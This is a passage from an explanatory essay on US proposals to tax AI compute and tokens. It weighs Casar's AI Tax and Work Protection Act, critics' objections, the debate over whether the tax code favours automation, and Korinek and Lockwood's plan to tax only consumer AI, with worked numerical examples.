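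Mallory McMorrow, a Senate candidate in Michigan, proposed a token tax in May. The AI Daily Brief's *The Case for an AI Token Tax* (2026) describes it as a "modest fee" of a fraction of a cent per token. Even a thousandth of a cent per token comes to $10 per million tokens, nearly fifteen times the September price. To match a 3% tax, the charge would have to be about two millionths of a cent per token, and Congress would need to keep lowering it as prices fell.

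A fixed charge per token would also cost some businesses more for the same work. The AI Daily Brief cites David Friedman, a critic of token taxes, who says that a text takes two to three times as many tokens in Mandarin as in English, and ten to fifteen times as many in some less widely used languages. A translation company working in those languages would owe far more tax per page than an English-language publisher.

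### Whether small firms would suffer most

ITIF offers no data for its claim that higher costs would deter smaller firms in particular, though small firms do use AI less. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charted the Census Bureau's October figures, in which 40.7% of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49. According to Poleg, who tracks the same survey, about a fifth of the very smallest businesses used AI in August.

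The share of all businesses using AI has risen over the past year. It was between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and about a quarter by December, according to Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Other surveys give much higher numbers because they ask different people. Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) compares the Census Bureau's 18% for late 2025 with a survey of individuals in which 41% used generative AI for work. Barrero and colleagues, who survey executives, put adoption at 78% of firms. The Census figure also counts every business equally, whatever its size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, finds that 18% of firms used AI last winter, or 32% when larger employers count for more.

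None of this shows that a tax would hit small firms harder. A business that uses no AI would owe nothing, and most small businesses that do use it seem to need only inexpensive AI. *How small businesses are really using AI around the country* (Scribner, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,474 owners who had been through a Goldman Sachs training program. About two thirds used AI for productivity and nearly as many for writing marketing material, while only 15% used it to write or fix software. An ordinary subscription can cover the first two uses, but software agents can use tokens all day.

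ITIF has a better case if it means small companies that build their products on AI. Ramp ranks businesses by spending per employee, so a ten-person start-up can be in the top 1% alongside a very large company. Such a start-up may have thin profits and no data center, like the software company that lost 36% of its profit. A tax could also stop a small firm from trying AI, although 34 cents a month per employee seems unlikely to deter it.

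The AI Daily Brief argues that a flat token tax would entrench large firms, because they can negotiate discounts, reserve capacity in advance and run models themselves. A discount would not reduce a fixed charge per token. Under a percentage tax, a 20% discount would also cut the tax by 20%, but firms with and without the discount would pay the same rate. Running models themselves would give large firms an advantage under a tax on sales.

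### Deciding what counts as compute

A business can also lose money working out whether it owes the tax. Albrecht asks whether a laptop running code or a phone correcting spelling would count, and what happens if the same work moves to the cloud. He expects that a narrow definition would let companies avoid the tax by relabeling their computing, while a broad one would tax everything with a processor. He says people who work in tax raised the same problem with robot taxes, and he asks whether a robot tax would cover cash machines.

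Researchers disagree about what counts as AI spending. Ramp counts model and coding subscriptions, tokens and rented GPUs, according to TechInformed, while Barrero and colleagues also include hardware and staff training. Tax lawyers would have a harder time agreeing, because companies would have money at stake. A software company that charges $50 a month for a product with some AI features could claim that AI accounts for only $5 of the price, and the tax authority would have to show otherwise.

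The administrative burden would depend on who has to file tax returns. Under a tax on token sales, model developers could add the tax to invoices they already send, and a customer such as an accounting firm would only have to pay the invoice. An annual tax on AI chips could require returns from film studios, universities and anyone else with many GPUs. Salinas's bill avoids much of this filing by excluding small data centers.

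Exemptions bring back the paperwork, because a hospital that wants a lower rate for medical AI has to document what it used its tokens for. Gopinath and Neiman describe a similar requirement in trade, where goods from Canada and Mexico can enter the United States largely free of tariffs if the importer documents where they were made. Importers claimed this treatment for less than half of the goods in 2024, when most tariffs were low, but for nearly 90% by September 2025, when tariffs were much higher. Many had apparently paid the small tariff to avoid the paperwork. Under a compute tax, a small clinic might likewise pay the full rate, while a hospital chain with a large AI bill claimed the exemption.

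The 2025 tariffs also support Albrecht's prediction that companies would lobby for exemptions. Gopinath and Neiman report an average official rate of 27.4% in September, but importers actually paid 14.1%. Part of the gap came from shipping delays and evasion, but the government also exempted certain products and even certain companies, including some that promised to build American factories. Semiconductors had an official rate of 24% and an actual rate of 9%. Such exemptions lower costs for the companies that get them and leave their competitors paying the full rate.

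A tax on token sales, unlike a tax on chips, would also miss businesses that download open-weight models and run them on their own machines, because they buy no tokens. Few businesses seem to use open models so far. Ramp found signs of them at 3.6% of businesses in its data, but it looked for payments to services that route requests among many models, which a company running its own model might not make. With a 3% tax, running a model this way saves money only if it costs less than 3% more than the pre-tax price of tokens. A higher rate would make it worthwhile for more companies, especially those large enough to keep the machines busy and employ people to run them.

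## How supporters answer

Supporters accept some of the critics' predictions. In May, ten weeks before he introduced his bill, Casar (2026) wrote in *Tax AI to Create Jobs* that slower adoption of AI by big companies would be "a feature as much as a bug". He and others dispute that rapid automation is good for most people, and they argue that the tax code already encourages too much of it. They also say that the rates they have in mind are low and that the money would go to workers.

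### Slowing automation on purpose

Casar wants to delay layoffs so that workers have more time to adapt, and Johnson also sees the tax as a way to slow automation. In a New York Times interview reprinted in MATR's *The bill to tax A.I. tokens* (2026), Casar compared a token tax to the child labor laws that followed the Industrial Revolution. Yang reasons that governments tax what they want less of, and he told CNBC in March that the government should therefore stop taxing labor and tax AI instead (Angelo, 2026, *Ex-presidential candidate Andrew Yang says it’s time to ‘stop taxing labor’*).

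Supporters who want the tax to protect jobs must also accept higher costs for businesses, as critics predict. A tax gives an employer a reason to keep a worker only if it makes AI more expensive for that employer. Casar writes that AI providers, not consumers, should pay the tax, but it would save no jobs directly if providers absorbed all of it instead of charging employers more.

A low tax would delay automation only briefly. If a worker costs $60,000 a year and AI can do the same job for $20,000, a 3% tax adds $600 and the employer still automates. The tax changes the decision only where AI is less than about 3% cheaper than the worker. As the previous section noted, the average price that Ramp's customers paid for tokens fell by 41% between March and September. If AI kept getting cheaper at that pace, a 3% tax would postpone the day when it undercuts a given worker by about ten days.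 A 30% tax would postpone it by three months, and delaying it by a year would require a tax of about 186%. Part of the fall came from customers switching to cheaper models, so the price of any one task may have fallen more slowly, in which case the delays would be longer.

Critics doubt that there is a wave of job losses for the tax to slow. ITIF estimates that at most 8% of jobs are at high risk of automation, and expects many of the people in them to find other work. It would rather spend on training and better unemployment insurance than tax compute. Muresianu points to an unemployment rate of 4.4%. But Moneywise cites an April estimate by Goldman Sachs that AI was reducing US job growth by 16,000 a month. That comes to 192,000 jobs a year, or roughly 0.1% of the labor force, which is a real effect but far from mass unemployment. Casar says he would rather prepare for a crisis that never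 comes than be caught without a plan.

His answer to the argument about foreign competition is weaker. He rejects "a race to the bottom" with China and told the Times that a country with mass unemployment would not be leading the world. That explains why he would accept some loss of competitiveness, but it doesn't address how much AI development would move abroad.

### Whether the tax code favors machines

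Brynjolfsson told the Journal that a company with 1,000 workers pays more in total taxes than a company that earns the same revenue with 1,000 machines. Much of the difference comes from payroll taxes. If the workers earn $60,000 each, their employer pays $60 million in wages and $4.6 million for its 7.65% share of the payroll tax. A company that spends $60 million on machines owes no payroll tax on them. Osmonbekov reports that Gates made a similar argument this summer, saying that the tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines".

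Supporters argue that a compute tax would correct this imbalance. A 3% tax on $60 million of AI would be $1.8 million, well under half of the employer's payroll tax, so it would only partly close the gap. A 10% tax would be $6 million, more than the employer's payroll tax.

Michel replies that the payroll tax doesn't discourage hiring in the way this comparison suggests. Economists generally think workers bear the employer's share through lower pay. In that case, the first company would have paid about $64.6 million in wages without the tax, so its labor costs are the same either way, and the tax reduces workers' take-home pay instead. This reply is weaker where wages cannot fall, such as for workers on the minimum wage.

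The best-known estimates of the imbalance come from *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* by Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), which compares effective tax rates, the share of income from labor or capital that the government takes after deductions. Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers*, which criticizes the paper, reports that it put the rate on labor at about 25% over forty years, while the rate on equipment, software and buildings fell from 15% in the 1990s to about 5%. Brookings' summary of the research, *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation*, gives a labor rate above 28.5%. Acemoglu and colleagues calculated that moving from the tax system of the 2010s to the best possible one would raise employment by about 4%.

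Much of the fall in the tax rate on capital came from depreciation rules, which determine when a company can deduct the cost of equipment from its taxable income. If a company buys $100,000 of chips and deducts the whole price at once, it saves $21,000 at the 21% corporate tax rate. If it has to spread the deduction evenly over five years, it saves the same total, but at 8% interest those savings are worth about $18,100 today.

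Congress made the rules more generous after the paper came out, with a 2025 tax law that lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment immediately. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* estimates that these changes reduced the cost of using business assets by an average of 2.3% in 2025, enough to raise investment by 1.4%. By Acemoglu and colleagues' measure, the law has therefore probably widened the gap again.

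Michel and Muresianu see the same rules as equal treatment, since companies have always deducted wages in full in the year they pay them. A company that buys a $100 machine and deducts the price immediately saves $21 in tax, so the machine costs it $79. If the machine earns $8 a year, the company pays 21% of that in tax and keeps $6.32, which is still 8% of $79. The corporate tax therefore falls on neither the normal return on the machine nor the company's wage bill. Buildings are a partial exception. According to Michel, companies must spread the cost of most structures outside manufacturing over three to four decades, presumably including the shell of a data center.

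The two sides also disagree about taxes on the people who receive the income. Workers owe income and payroll taxes on wages, and investors may owe tax on dividends and capital gains. Michel cites a Treasury estimate that the average federal tax rate on labor is 17%, and estimates by the economist Kyle Pomerleau that average effective rates on investment are between the mid-20s and the mid-30s. If those figures are right, labor is taxed at a lower rate than investment. Michel also compares top rates, which are about 40% for both, but that comparison assumes companies pay the full 21% corporate tax. Ramzanali cites much lower effective rates for some of the companies building data centers, including 2.4% for Microsoft and 7.9% for Alphabet. Immediate deductions probably explain part of the difference, and they leave companies less to deduct in later years.

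Even if the imbalance is as large as Acemoglu and colleagues say, a compute tax is an indirect way to fix it. It would raise the cost of AI that replaces nobody, and it would do nothing about warehouse robots or self-checkout machines. Brynjolfsson would correct the difference in taxes directly. A lower payroll tax, for example, would make workers cheaper compared with every kind of machine without changing the price of AI. But it would also reduce government revenue, while a compute tax would increase it. The Cato Institute's *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth* proposes to cut income and payroll taxes and pay for the cuts with lower spending, which few supporters of a compute tax would accept.

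Another option is to end immediate deductions for data centers, as Wyden and Senator Mark Warner of Virginia would both do, according to Leddy. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a think tank that favors higher taxes on the wealthy, wants depreciation rules that treat AI and labor about equally. The 2025 changes made business assets about 2.3% cheaper to use, so reversing them for data centers might have about the same effect as a small compute tax, without requiring a new tax or a definition of compute. Critics would still object that warehouses full of other equipment kept the deduction.

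### Harm that employers do not count

Economists do not usually treat a lost job as a reason for a tax, because the cheaper method that replaced the worker benefits customers or owners. The argument for taxing automation depends on workers losing more than the company gains.

Suppose a customer service worker earns $20 an hour and their next best option is worth $14. If AI can do the job for $19, the company switches and saves $1 an hour, but the worker loses $6, so the country is $5 an hour worse off. If AI could do the job for $10, the company would save $10, and the country would be $4 an hour better off after counting the worker's loss. Acemoglu and colleagues think too much recent automation resembles the $19 case. In their model, the least valuable automation adds little to productivity but displaces workers and pushes employment below the level that would be best for society.

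A tax can partly separate the two cases. At 6%, the $19 service would cost $20.14 and the company would keep its worker, while the $10 service would cost $10.60 and the company would still automate. This is a good argument for a small tax, because such a tax would prevent only the automation that saves employers the least. At 3%, though, the $19 service would cost $19.57, and the company would still automate.

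The same 6% tax would also stop some uses of AI that displace nobody. If a drug company needs $10 of compute to run a simulation worth $10.50 to it, the tax raises the price to $10.60 and the simulation is no longer worth running. Acemoglu and colleagues recommend a narrower measure, an additional tax on automation, and only if the government cannot fix the taxes on labor and capital directly. Restrepo, who wrote the paper with them, also warned the Journal that a compute tax would hit drug discovery and fraud detection. His two positions are consistent because a tax on the tasks that machines take from workers would leave those uses alone, though it is difficult to tell those tasks from others.

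Acemoglu and colleagues cite self-checkout machines as automation that displaces cashiers without making anyone more productive. The Tax Foundation objects that this leaves out the useful work the cashiers can do afterward. In the customer service example, if the worker soon finds a job at $19.50, the loss is only 50 cents an hour and the switch to AI is worthwhile. The case for the tax therefore depends on how quickly displaced workers find new jobs and how well those jobs pay.

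In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz ask when a government should steer innovation toward technologies that increase the demand for workers. In their framework, steering does the most good where the safety net compensates people poorly for their losses. As technology makes labor less valuable, the benefits of steering first grow and then shrink, and the government then does better to redistribute income directly. So the argument for slowing automation could be strongest in the next few years and weaken if AI became able to do nearly everything. A compute tax would be a crude way to steer, because it would tax AI that helps a nurse at the same rate as AI that replaces a clerk.

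Automation might also hurt other businesses. A company that lays off 100 people saves all of their wages, but most of the spending those people cut would have gone to other companies. If many companies automate at once, each may lose sales because of the others' layoffs. The harm depends on where the savings go. ITIF expects automation to lower prices, leading people to buy more and companies to hire more. That seems more likely if the savings reach ordinary customers quickly than if they stay with a few owners who spend little of them.

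### The dispute over labor's share of income

Supporters who want to protect government revenue often start from labor's share of national income, the part that goes to workers rather than owners of capital. In their Brookings article, Korinek and Lockwood write that this share has fallen in recent decades and that many economists expect AI to speed up the decline. Since most federal revenue comes from taxes on labor, they worry that the tax base will shrink.

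Critics give two accounts that do not quite agree. Michel says labor's share is close to its historical average of 69%. It rose until the early 2000s, fell modestly and has since recovered. ITIF accepts that the share has declined but says machines did not cause it. ITIF says the lost income went to housing, as rent and mortgage payments, and to the self-employed, whose income also comes largely from their work. It puts labor's share at about 57%. Michel's figure is higher at least in part because he leaves out depreciation, the money companies need to replace worn-out equipment.

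ITIF also calculates that tax revenue would decline only if labor's share fell by five percentage points in one year. The share has fallen by about 0.1% a year over the past 73 years, so a sudden collapse in revenue is unlikely. But supporters can worry about a slower change, in which the share falls by one point a year for a decade. By ITIF's test, revenue would not drop in any year, but it would grow more slowly than the economy while the cost of helping displaced workers rose.

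The budget forecasts that Gordon and Patel describe are harder for supporters to answer. The economists Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner modeled several futures, from one in which AI benefits nearly everyone to one in which it displaces millions of workers. In every scenario, AI lowers federal debt in 2056 by 39 to 49 percentage points from the 175% of annual output it would otherwise reach. The reduction is largest in the scenario where workers lose their jobs and the gains go to people at the top. Growth in profits more than makes up for the lost taxes on wages, even though the government taxes capital lightly. If it taxed those gains at ordinary rates, the debt would fall below today's level of 101%.

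The forecasts therefore weaken the claim that AI will leave the government short of money, but not the claim that many workers could lose their incomes. There is also still a good argument for taxing profits more heavily. Casar prefers to tax AI directly because corporate profits may have little to do with AI, and because his tax would work even if employers laid people off before AI companies made any money. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. A tax on their sales would raise money now, but companies that are losing money are the least able to pay it.

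### Low rates and payments to people

Supporters in the AI industry mention rates of up to about 10%. Amodei proposes a 3% tax, which his own company would have to send in, and would redistribute the money. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, has said that his company, as a customer, would pay a 10% tax on its token use, according to Osmonbekov. Their willingness is some evidence that AI companies and their customers could live with such a tax, though DuckDuckGo's acceptance of 10% is little evidence that a start-up spending most of its revenue on tokens could do the same.

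At these rates, the harm to innovation would probably be modest, because the loss from a tax grows with the square of the rate. Korinek and Albrecht both point out that low rates also raise little revenue. A 3% tax on business spending on AI would raise $8.4 billion, or about $32 a year for each American adult if the government paid it directly to the public, as Yang wants. The basic income of $1,000 a month that he promised in his 2020 presidential campaign would cost more than $3 trillion a year. That is more than twice the total AI spending in 2027, $1.4 trillion, in the optimistic projection that Michel cites.

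Yang's plan to stop taxing labor faces the same problem. The individual income tax raised $2.6 trillion in 2025, according to Angelo, and people making $100,000 or less paid about 15% of it, or $390 billion. Replacing even that part would take a 28% tax on $1.4 trillion of AI spending, assuming nobody cut their spending in response.

Supporters can reply that revenue from the tax would grow as job losses did, because companies replacing workers on a large scale would be spending far more on AI than they do now. But Amodei has said that unemployment could rise to as much as 20%, which would put roughly 26 million more Americans out of work. A 3% tax on the projected $1.4 trillion in AI spending would give each of them about $1,600 a year. A low tax rate could fund large benefits for displaced workers only if AI spending grew to several times that projection.

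### The AI Tax and Work Protection Act

Casar's bill deals with this by starting with low rates and raising them as unemployment rises. He introduced it as H.R. 10044 with Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Sara Jacobs of California. According to *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by the legislation tracker PRIA, the bill covers certain companies that develop, modify or sell access to foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other AI products run. Each company would owe 2% of the market value of its tokens or 3% of its AI revenue, whichever is more. AI revenue includes certain dealings with related companies. The token amount is larger only when the tokens are worth more than 1.5 times the revenue. Casar told the Times that using both calculations prevents companies from avoiding the tax by redefining a token. In May he had suggested measuring tokens and the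 underlying computing power, with a higher rate for big corporate users. The bill measures market value and revenue instead, so it would not need adjusting each time tokens became cheaper.

The bill also covers some businesses that a tax on sales would miss. A company that runs an open-weight model owes the tax if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs, according to Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). This condition limits the tax to the automation that worries supporters. But a company could say it installed the model to improve its service and that the layoffs had another cause, so the government would have to establish the company's reasons.

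The bill would exempt some research and nonprofit uses. This partly answers Restrepo's concern about useful applications, although a bank that uses AI to detect fraud would not obviously qualify. The tax would start one year after the bill became law, and the Treasury could suspend or adjust it in an extraordinary national emergency.

Both rates would rise once unemployment passed 5% on the U-4 measure, which adds to the official count people who have stopped looking for work because they think there is none. Unemployment also rises for reasons unrelated to AI. It reached 10% in October 2009, after the financial crisis, and a similar recession would raise the tax on AI just as businesses were struggling. The extra money would still help create jobs when people needed them, but critics could fairly say that AI companies and their customers would be paying for a downturn they did not cause.

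All of the revenue would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration, which Casar modeled on the New Deal agency that employed millions in the 1930s. The new agency would give grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and nonprofits to hire people for work such as child care and housing construction. The jobs would have to be full-time, defined as at least 30 hours a week, and include health coverage and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. Up to a fifth of the fund could pay for job training. Casar prefers this to Yang's payments because he thinks Americans want to work, and he told the Times he finds a small universal basic income "dystopic".

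If each job cost $60,000 a year with benefits, $8.4 billion would pay for 140,000 jobs. One percentage point of unemployment is about 1.7 million people, and employing them all would cost $102 billion, or 36% of current business spending on AI. If that spending reached $1.4 trillion, a tax rate of a little over 7% would cover the cost. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University whom Casar's office quotes, sees the tax as a kind of insurance. If AI does not replace millions of workers, the tax will raise little, and if it does, the country will need the money. Her argument is sound about timing, but whether the tax raises enough depends on AI spending growing at least as fast as the number of people out of work.

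The bill has not advanced far. It was introduced on August 6 and referred to the House committees on Education and Workforce and on Ways and Means (U.S. Congress, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, 2026). Ro Khanna of California joined as a cosponsor two weeks later, and PRIA lists no roll-call votes. All four sponsors are Democrats, and the bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January. In September, Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced a bill with a similar aim. It would create a trust fund for workers, paid for by the companies that benefit most from AI (Office of Sen. Mark Kelly, *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share*, 2026).

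The public may be more receptive than Congress. Ramzanali, who supports Casar's bill, cites a poll in which 64% of voters in presidential battleground states favored new taxes on AI and big technology companies. In another, 69% of working-class voters favored taxing large corporations that replace workers with AI to fund support for workers. Political groups published both polls, and neither result shows how people would feel about paying more for AI themselves.

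### Slowing AI or raising money

Casar wants his tax to save jobs by slowing automation and to fund new jobs with the revenue. His plan therefore faces the conflict Gordon and Patel describe between slowing AI and raising money.

In the earlier example, buyers spend $100 billion before the tax, and each percentage point of tax cuts AI use by 1% of its original level. A 10% tax raises $9 billion. A 50% tax raises the most, $25 billion, but halves AI use. A 90% tax cuts use by 90% and raises only $9 billion, the same as the 10% tax. Real companies may respond more or less strongly, which would change these figures, but the conflict would remain.

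A middle rate, such as 30%, would cut AI use by 30% and still raise a good deal of money, but buyers would bear the heavy losses described earlier. Casar's starting rates of 2% or 3% are far lower, so his tax would mainly raise money, and his argument that slower adoption is a benefit matters little until unemployment pushes the rates up. Slowing automation, as Johnson wants, would require a much higher rate from the start, which would also make the critics' warnings about innovation and costs much more serious.

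Gordon and Patel add that a narrow AI tax could create a "fiscal illusion", in which lawmakers believe they have dealt with the national debt when they have barely reduced it. Gordon and Patel would tax capital income in general more heavily, including profits from AI. That would raise money without making AI more expensive to use than other technology, so it would suit Yang's goal better than Johnson's.

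## The proposal to tax consumers' use of AI and exempt businesses

As a compromise, Korinek and Lockwood propose leaving compute untaxed for now and taxing AI only when people buy it for private use. In their January article for Brookings, they write that token taxes should apply to consumer chatbots but not to AI systems used in manufacturing or research. Brookings disclosed with the article that Korinek serves unpaid on Anthropic's advisory council, and stated that the company had no input into the analysis and no right to review it. Any company that sells AI to businesses would benefit from the exemption, but Anthropic's chief executive supports a 3% tax that would seem to include sales to businesses.

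### Two stages of AI taxation

Korinek and Lockwood's advice depends on who consumes what the economy produces. In the first stage, which they think may already have begun, AI does more and more of the work but people are still the consumers. Wages become a smaller part of national income, so taxes on wages raise less. In their technical paper's model, the most that labor taxes can raise, as a share of output, falls toward zero as capital's share of income approaches 100%.

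Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on consumption taxes in this stage, because people still spend money, whatever its source. With a 25% tax on everything people buy, a worker who spends $100 of wages gets $80 of goods and pays $20 in tax, the same as under a 20% tax on wages. But someone living on savings would pay the consumption tax and not the wage tax. If the rate never changes, the consumption tax doesn't discourage saving, because people pay the same rate whether they spend now or later.

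In the second stage, AI systems produce most of the value and use much of it themselves, for example to build more data centers and power plants. This could happen because AI systems accumulate resources for their own purposes, or because a few owners are so rich that they reinvest nearly everything. A tax on consumption would then miss most of the economy. The government would have to tax capital, and a compute tax would be one way to do that.

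Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing the capital that AI systems control to harvesting a growing tree. Suppose AI systems control $1 trillion of capital, which grows to $1.2 trillion in a year after whatever they spend on their own goals. A 4% tax gives people $48 billion and leaves $1.152 trillion to keep growing. A 50% tax gives people $600 billion immediately but leaves only $600 billion to grow, so later taxes raise less. In the simplest version of the model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4% a year. If people also dislike large differences between what they consume now and later, the best rate in this example is about 11%.

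The model has a single government, and its AI owner cannot move capital abroad. A compute tax would also miss whatever the AI systems owned besides computers. The 4% figure is therefore little help in choosing a rate for a compute tax today, and Korinek and Lockwood describe the second stage as hypothetical. They sort the main proposals as follows:

| Proposal | What it taxes | When Korinek and Lockwood would use it |
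|---|---|---|
| Compute tax on hardware | Capital | Mainly the second stage, on autonomous AI systems |
| Robot tax | Capital | Mainly the second stage, on robots that AI systems own |
| Token tax | Consumption | First stage, with businesses exempt |
| Tax on robot services, such as home cleaning | Consumption | First stage, when a household buys the service |
| Digital services tax, such as on AI subscriptions | Consumption | First stage, through an existing VAT |

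Korinek and Lockwood make an exception for taxes on capital, including compute and robots, where a government cannot tax consumption enough. This exception arguably applies to the United States, where a new consumption tax would be unpopular, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). A supporter of a modest compute tax could fairly cite the exception, although Korinek and Lockwood recommend building up consumption taxes instead.

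### A $100 AI bill for a business and a household

An accounting firm and a household each buy $100 of AI, and the tax rate is 10%. Assume for now that the provider adds the whole tax to its price.

American states usually use certificates to exempt business purchases from sales tax. The accounting firm would give the AI provider a certificate of business use, and the provider would bill it $100. The household has no certificate, so the provider would bill it $110 and send $10 to the government.

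A VAT has the same result, but the business pays the tax first and recovers it later. The provider bills each customer $110 and sends $10 of each payment to the government. The accounting firm then subtracts its $10 from the VAT it owes on its own sales, or claims a refund if it owes less than that. The household makes no taxable sales, so it can't recover its $10.

| | Business with a certificate | Business with a VAT credit | Household |
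|---|---|---|---|
| Price before tax | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Tax on the bill | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| Credit or refund | $0 | $10 | $0 |
| Final cost to the buyer | $100 | $100 | $110 |
| Government keeps | $0 | $0 | $10 |

An exemption for resale alone would be too narrow. It would cover a software company that buys tokens, resells them inside an app and charges the tax to the app's users, but not the accounting firm, which uses the tokens itself. Korinek and Lockwood's plan therefore needs an exemption for all business inputs, which *Modernizing State Sales Taxes* (Walczak 2024) recommends for state sales taxes in general.

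Certificates are simpler than credits but easier to abuse, because a household that falsely claims to be a business saves $10 immediately. Under a VAT, the government already has the $10, and the household would have to file a false return to get it back. In *MTC Meeting*, a slide presentation to state tax officials, Appleby (2026) raises another problem with certificates: what to do when the business's own product is not subject to sales tax.

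That problem would be common under a tax that covered only AI. With a broad 10% VAT, an accounting firm that charges a client $1,000 adds $100 in tax, subtracts its $10 credit and sends the government $90. The AI provider sends the other $10, so the government taxes the full value of the work, including the AI's part. With a tax only on consumers' AI, the firm adds no tax to the client's bill, and the government collects nothing on the AI the firm used. A household would pay the tax if it prepared its tax return with a chatbot, but not if it hired an accountant who used the same chatbot.

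### How well this answers the objections

The exemption removes the direct cost to businesses. Even a software company that spends most of its revenue on tokens would pay no more for them, and the tax could not cascade from one business to the next. Drug companies could use AI for research, and banks for fraud detection, at the old price. The exemption only partly addresses the objection about innovation, because developers would still lose some sales to consumers and have less money to invest.

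The plan would probably raise much less money than a tax on business spending. A 3% tax on a $20 monthly chatbot subscription would raise $7.20 a year. To match the $8.4 billion that a 3% tax would raise from business spending on AI, the government would need to tax about 1.2 billion subscriptions, more than four for every American adult. If 50 million people subscribed, the tax rate would have to be 70%, even if nobody canceled. The $8.4 billion is an overestimate, but a tax on consumer subscriptions at any modest rate would raise well under half that amount.

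People who use free chatbots also have no bill to tax. Korinek and Lockwood mention a fee per thousand words or images, which could apply to free use, but the provider would then have to pay it from advertising or other income, or start charging users. The tax would raise more as AI services take up more of household spending. Lockwood told Bloomberg Government that a consumption tax could raise a lot of revenue if wages collapsed while consumer spending stayed high. That seems right for a broad consumption tax, but a tax on chatbots alone would cover only a small part of that spending.

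Separating work from private use would be difficult because many people use one subscription for both. Suppose a freelance designer pays $20 a month for a chatbot and uses it 60% for clients and 40% for recipes and travel plans. A 10% tax on the private part would be 80 cents a month, hardly worth keeping records for. The government could instead exempt business accounts and tax personal ones, however they were used. The designer would then pay $2 a month or open a business account, and an employee who used a personal account at work would pay tax on a business input. These mistakes would cost little at such low rates, but they would matter more if the government relied on the tax for substantial revenue.

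Exempting businesses also means the tax would not slow automation at work. In the earlier customer service example, a 6% tax was enough to save the worker's job, but with businesses exempt, the company would automate. A tax on consumers would therefore do very little of what Johnson wants. It would also remove the link Casar wants between layoffs and revenue, because a bank could replace a thousand clerks with AI and owe nothing.

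Korinek and Lockwood accept that taxes on robots, compute or tokens could also steer companies toward inventions that help workers. A government that exempted businesses would need another policy to do that.

### Whether AI needs a consumption tax of its own

Lockwood and Sean Bray, the Tax Foundation's vice president of global tax policy, both think consumption taxes could replace some of the revenue lost if AI reduces wages. They disagree about taxing AI specifically. Lockwood told Bloomberg Government he was open to a token tax, while Bray said an excise tax on AI would harm innovation and competitiveness and called it a "new, regressive tax" that consumers would end up paying. Bray would extend existing VATs to digital services they do not yet cover.

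A regressive tax takes a larger share of income from poorer people. A 10% tax on a $20 monthly subscription costs $24 a year, which is 0.08% of income for a household earning $30,000 and 0.008% for one earning $300,000. But extending a 10% VAT to the same subscription would cost both households the same amount. Bray's objection about fairness therefore also applies to his alternative, unless poorer households spend relatively more on AI than on the other digital services he would tax.

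Lockwood pointed out that governments can make consumption taxes less regressive by making exceptions for certain income brackets, but conceded that this would be politically difficult. Korinek and Lockwood also suggest taxing each household's income minus its net savings, at rates that rise with spending. A household that earned $80,000 and saved $10,000 would pay tax on $70,000. This would be fairer than a flat tax on subscriptions, but it would make a token tax unnecessary, because the government would already be taxing the household's spending on AI.

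Bray has the better argument against a special rate for AI, at least for now, and Korinek and Lockwood's theory supports him. They say that in today's economy a government should tax most consumer goods equally, so that taxes do not influence what people buy. A household choosing between a chatbot and a human tutor should face the same tax on both. They see more room for different rates once wages matter less, such as higher rates on digital services that are easy to monitor.

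Bunn and Muresianu (2026), in *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong*, draw the opposite conclusion from how easy a token tax would be to collect. The early United States relied on tariffs and excise taxes largely because officials could collect money more easily at ports and distilleries than from every person and business. Technology later made broad taxes on income and consumption practical, and Bunn and Muresianu think a token tax would reverse that progress.

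Bray's plan makes more sense in the roughly 170 countries that have a VAT than in the United States, where the closest equivalent is state sales tax. It isn't always clear how these taxes apply to AI. According to TaxProf Blog, someone who buys tokens often receives no copy of the model or its software, so a state must first decide what kind of product the buyer has bought. Applying the ordinary sales tax to AI subscriptions would at least treat them like other purchases. Because the tax would be based on the subscription's price, it also wouldn't require counting tokens. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, told Bloomberg Government that he doubts anyone can reliably identify a single token.

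Albrecht, the chief economist of the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), thinks Korinek and Lockwood's proposal has little to do with a compute tax. Once businesses are exempt, he writes, it is "a regular sales tax or VAT on AI consumer services". He is right about how it works, which explains why people who firmly oppose a compute tax can accept a tax on consumers. But supporters of a compute tax would get a different policy, in which different people pay and most workplaces are unaffected.

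### Plans that tax businesses and spare consumers

The token tax that Michigan state senator McMorrow proposed in May would have applied to commercial use of AI, almost exactly the reverse of Korinek and Lockwood's plan. At the same 10% rate, the accounting firm's $100 bill would rise to $110 and the household's would stay at $100.

Accounts of Mallory McMorrow's plan differ on which businesses would pay. NOTUS's *AI Is Scaring American Workers. Mallory McMorrow Sees An Opportunity* describes a tax on large corporations' use of AI, which would fund apprenticeships in jobs that AI is unlikely to automate. Transformer's *Do voters care about existential AI risks?* describes a charge on companies that automated jobs away, which would fund retraining and apprenticeships, and a token tax on all companies using AI, which would support food assistance and Medicaid, the public health insurance program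 for people with low incomes.

Unlike a tax on consumers, her plan keeps the incentive to employ people, and it would probably have a much larger tax base. But it taxes a business input, and Diamond and Mirrlees's result is an argument against such taxes. Households might still bear some of the tax if companies raised their prices to cover it.

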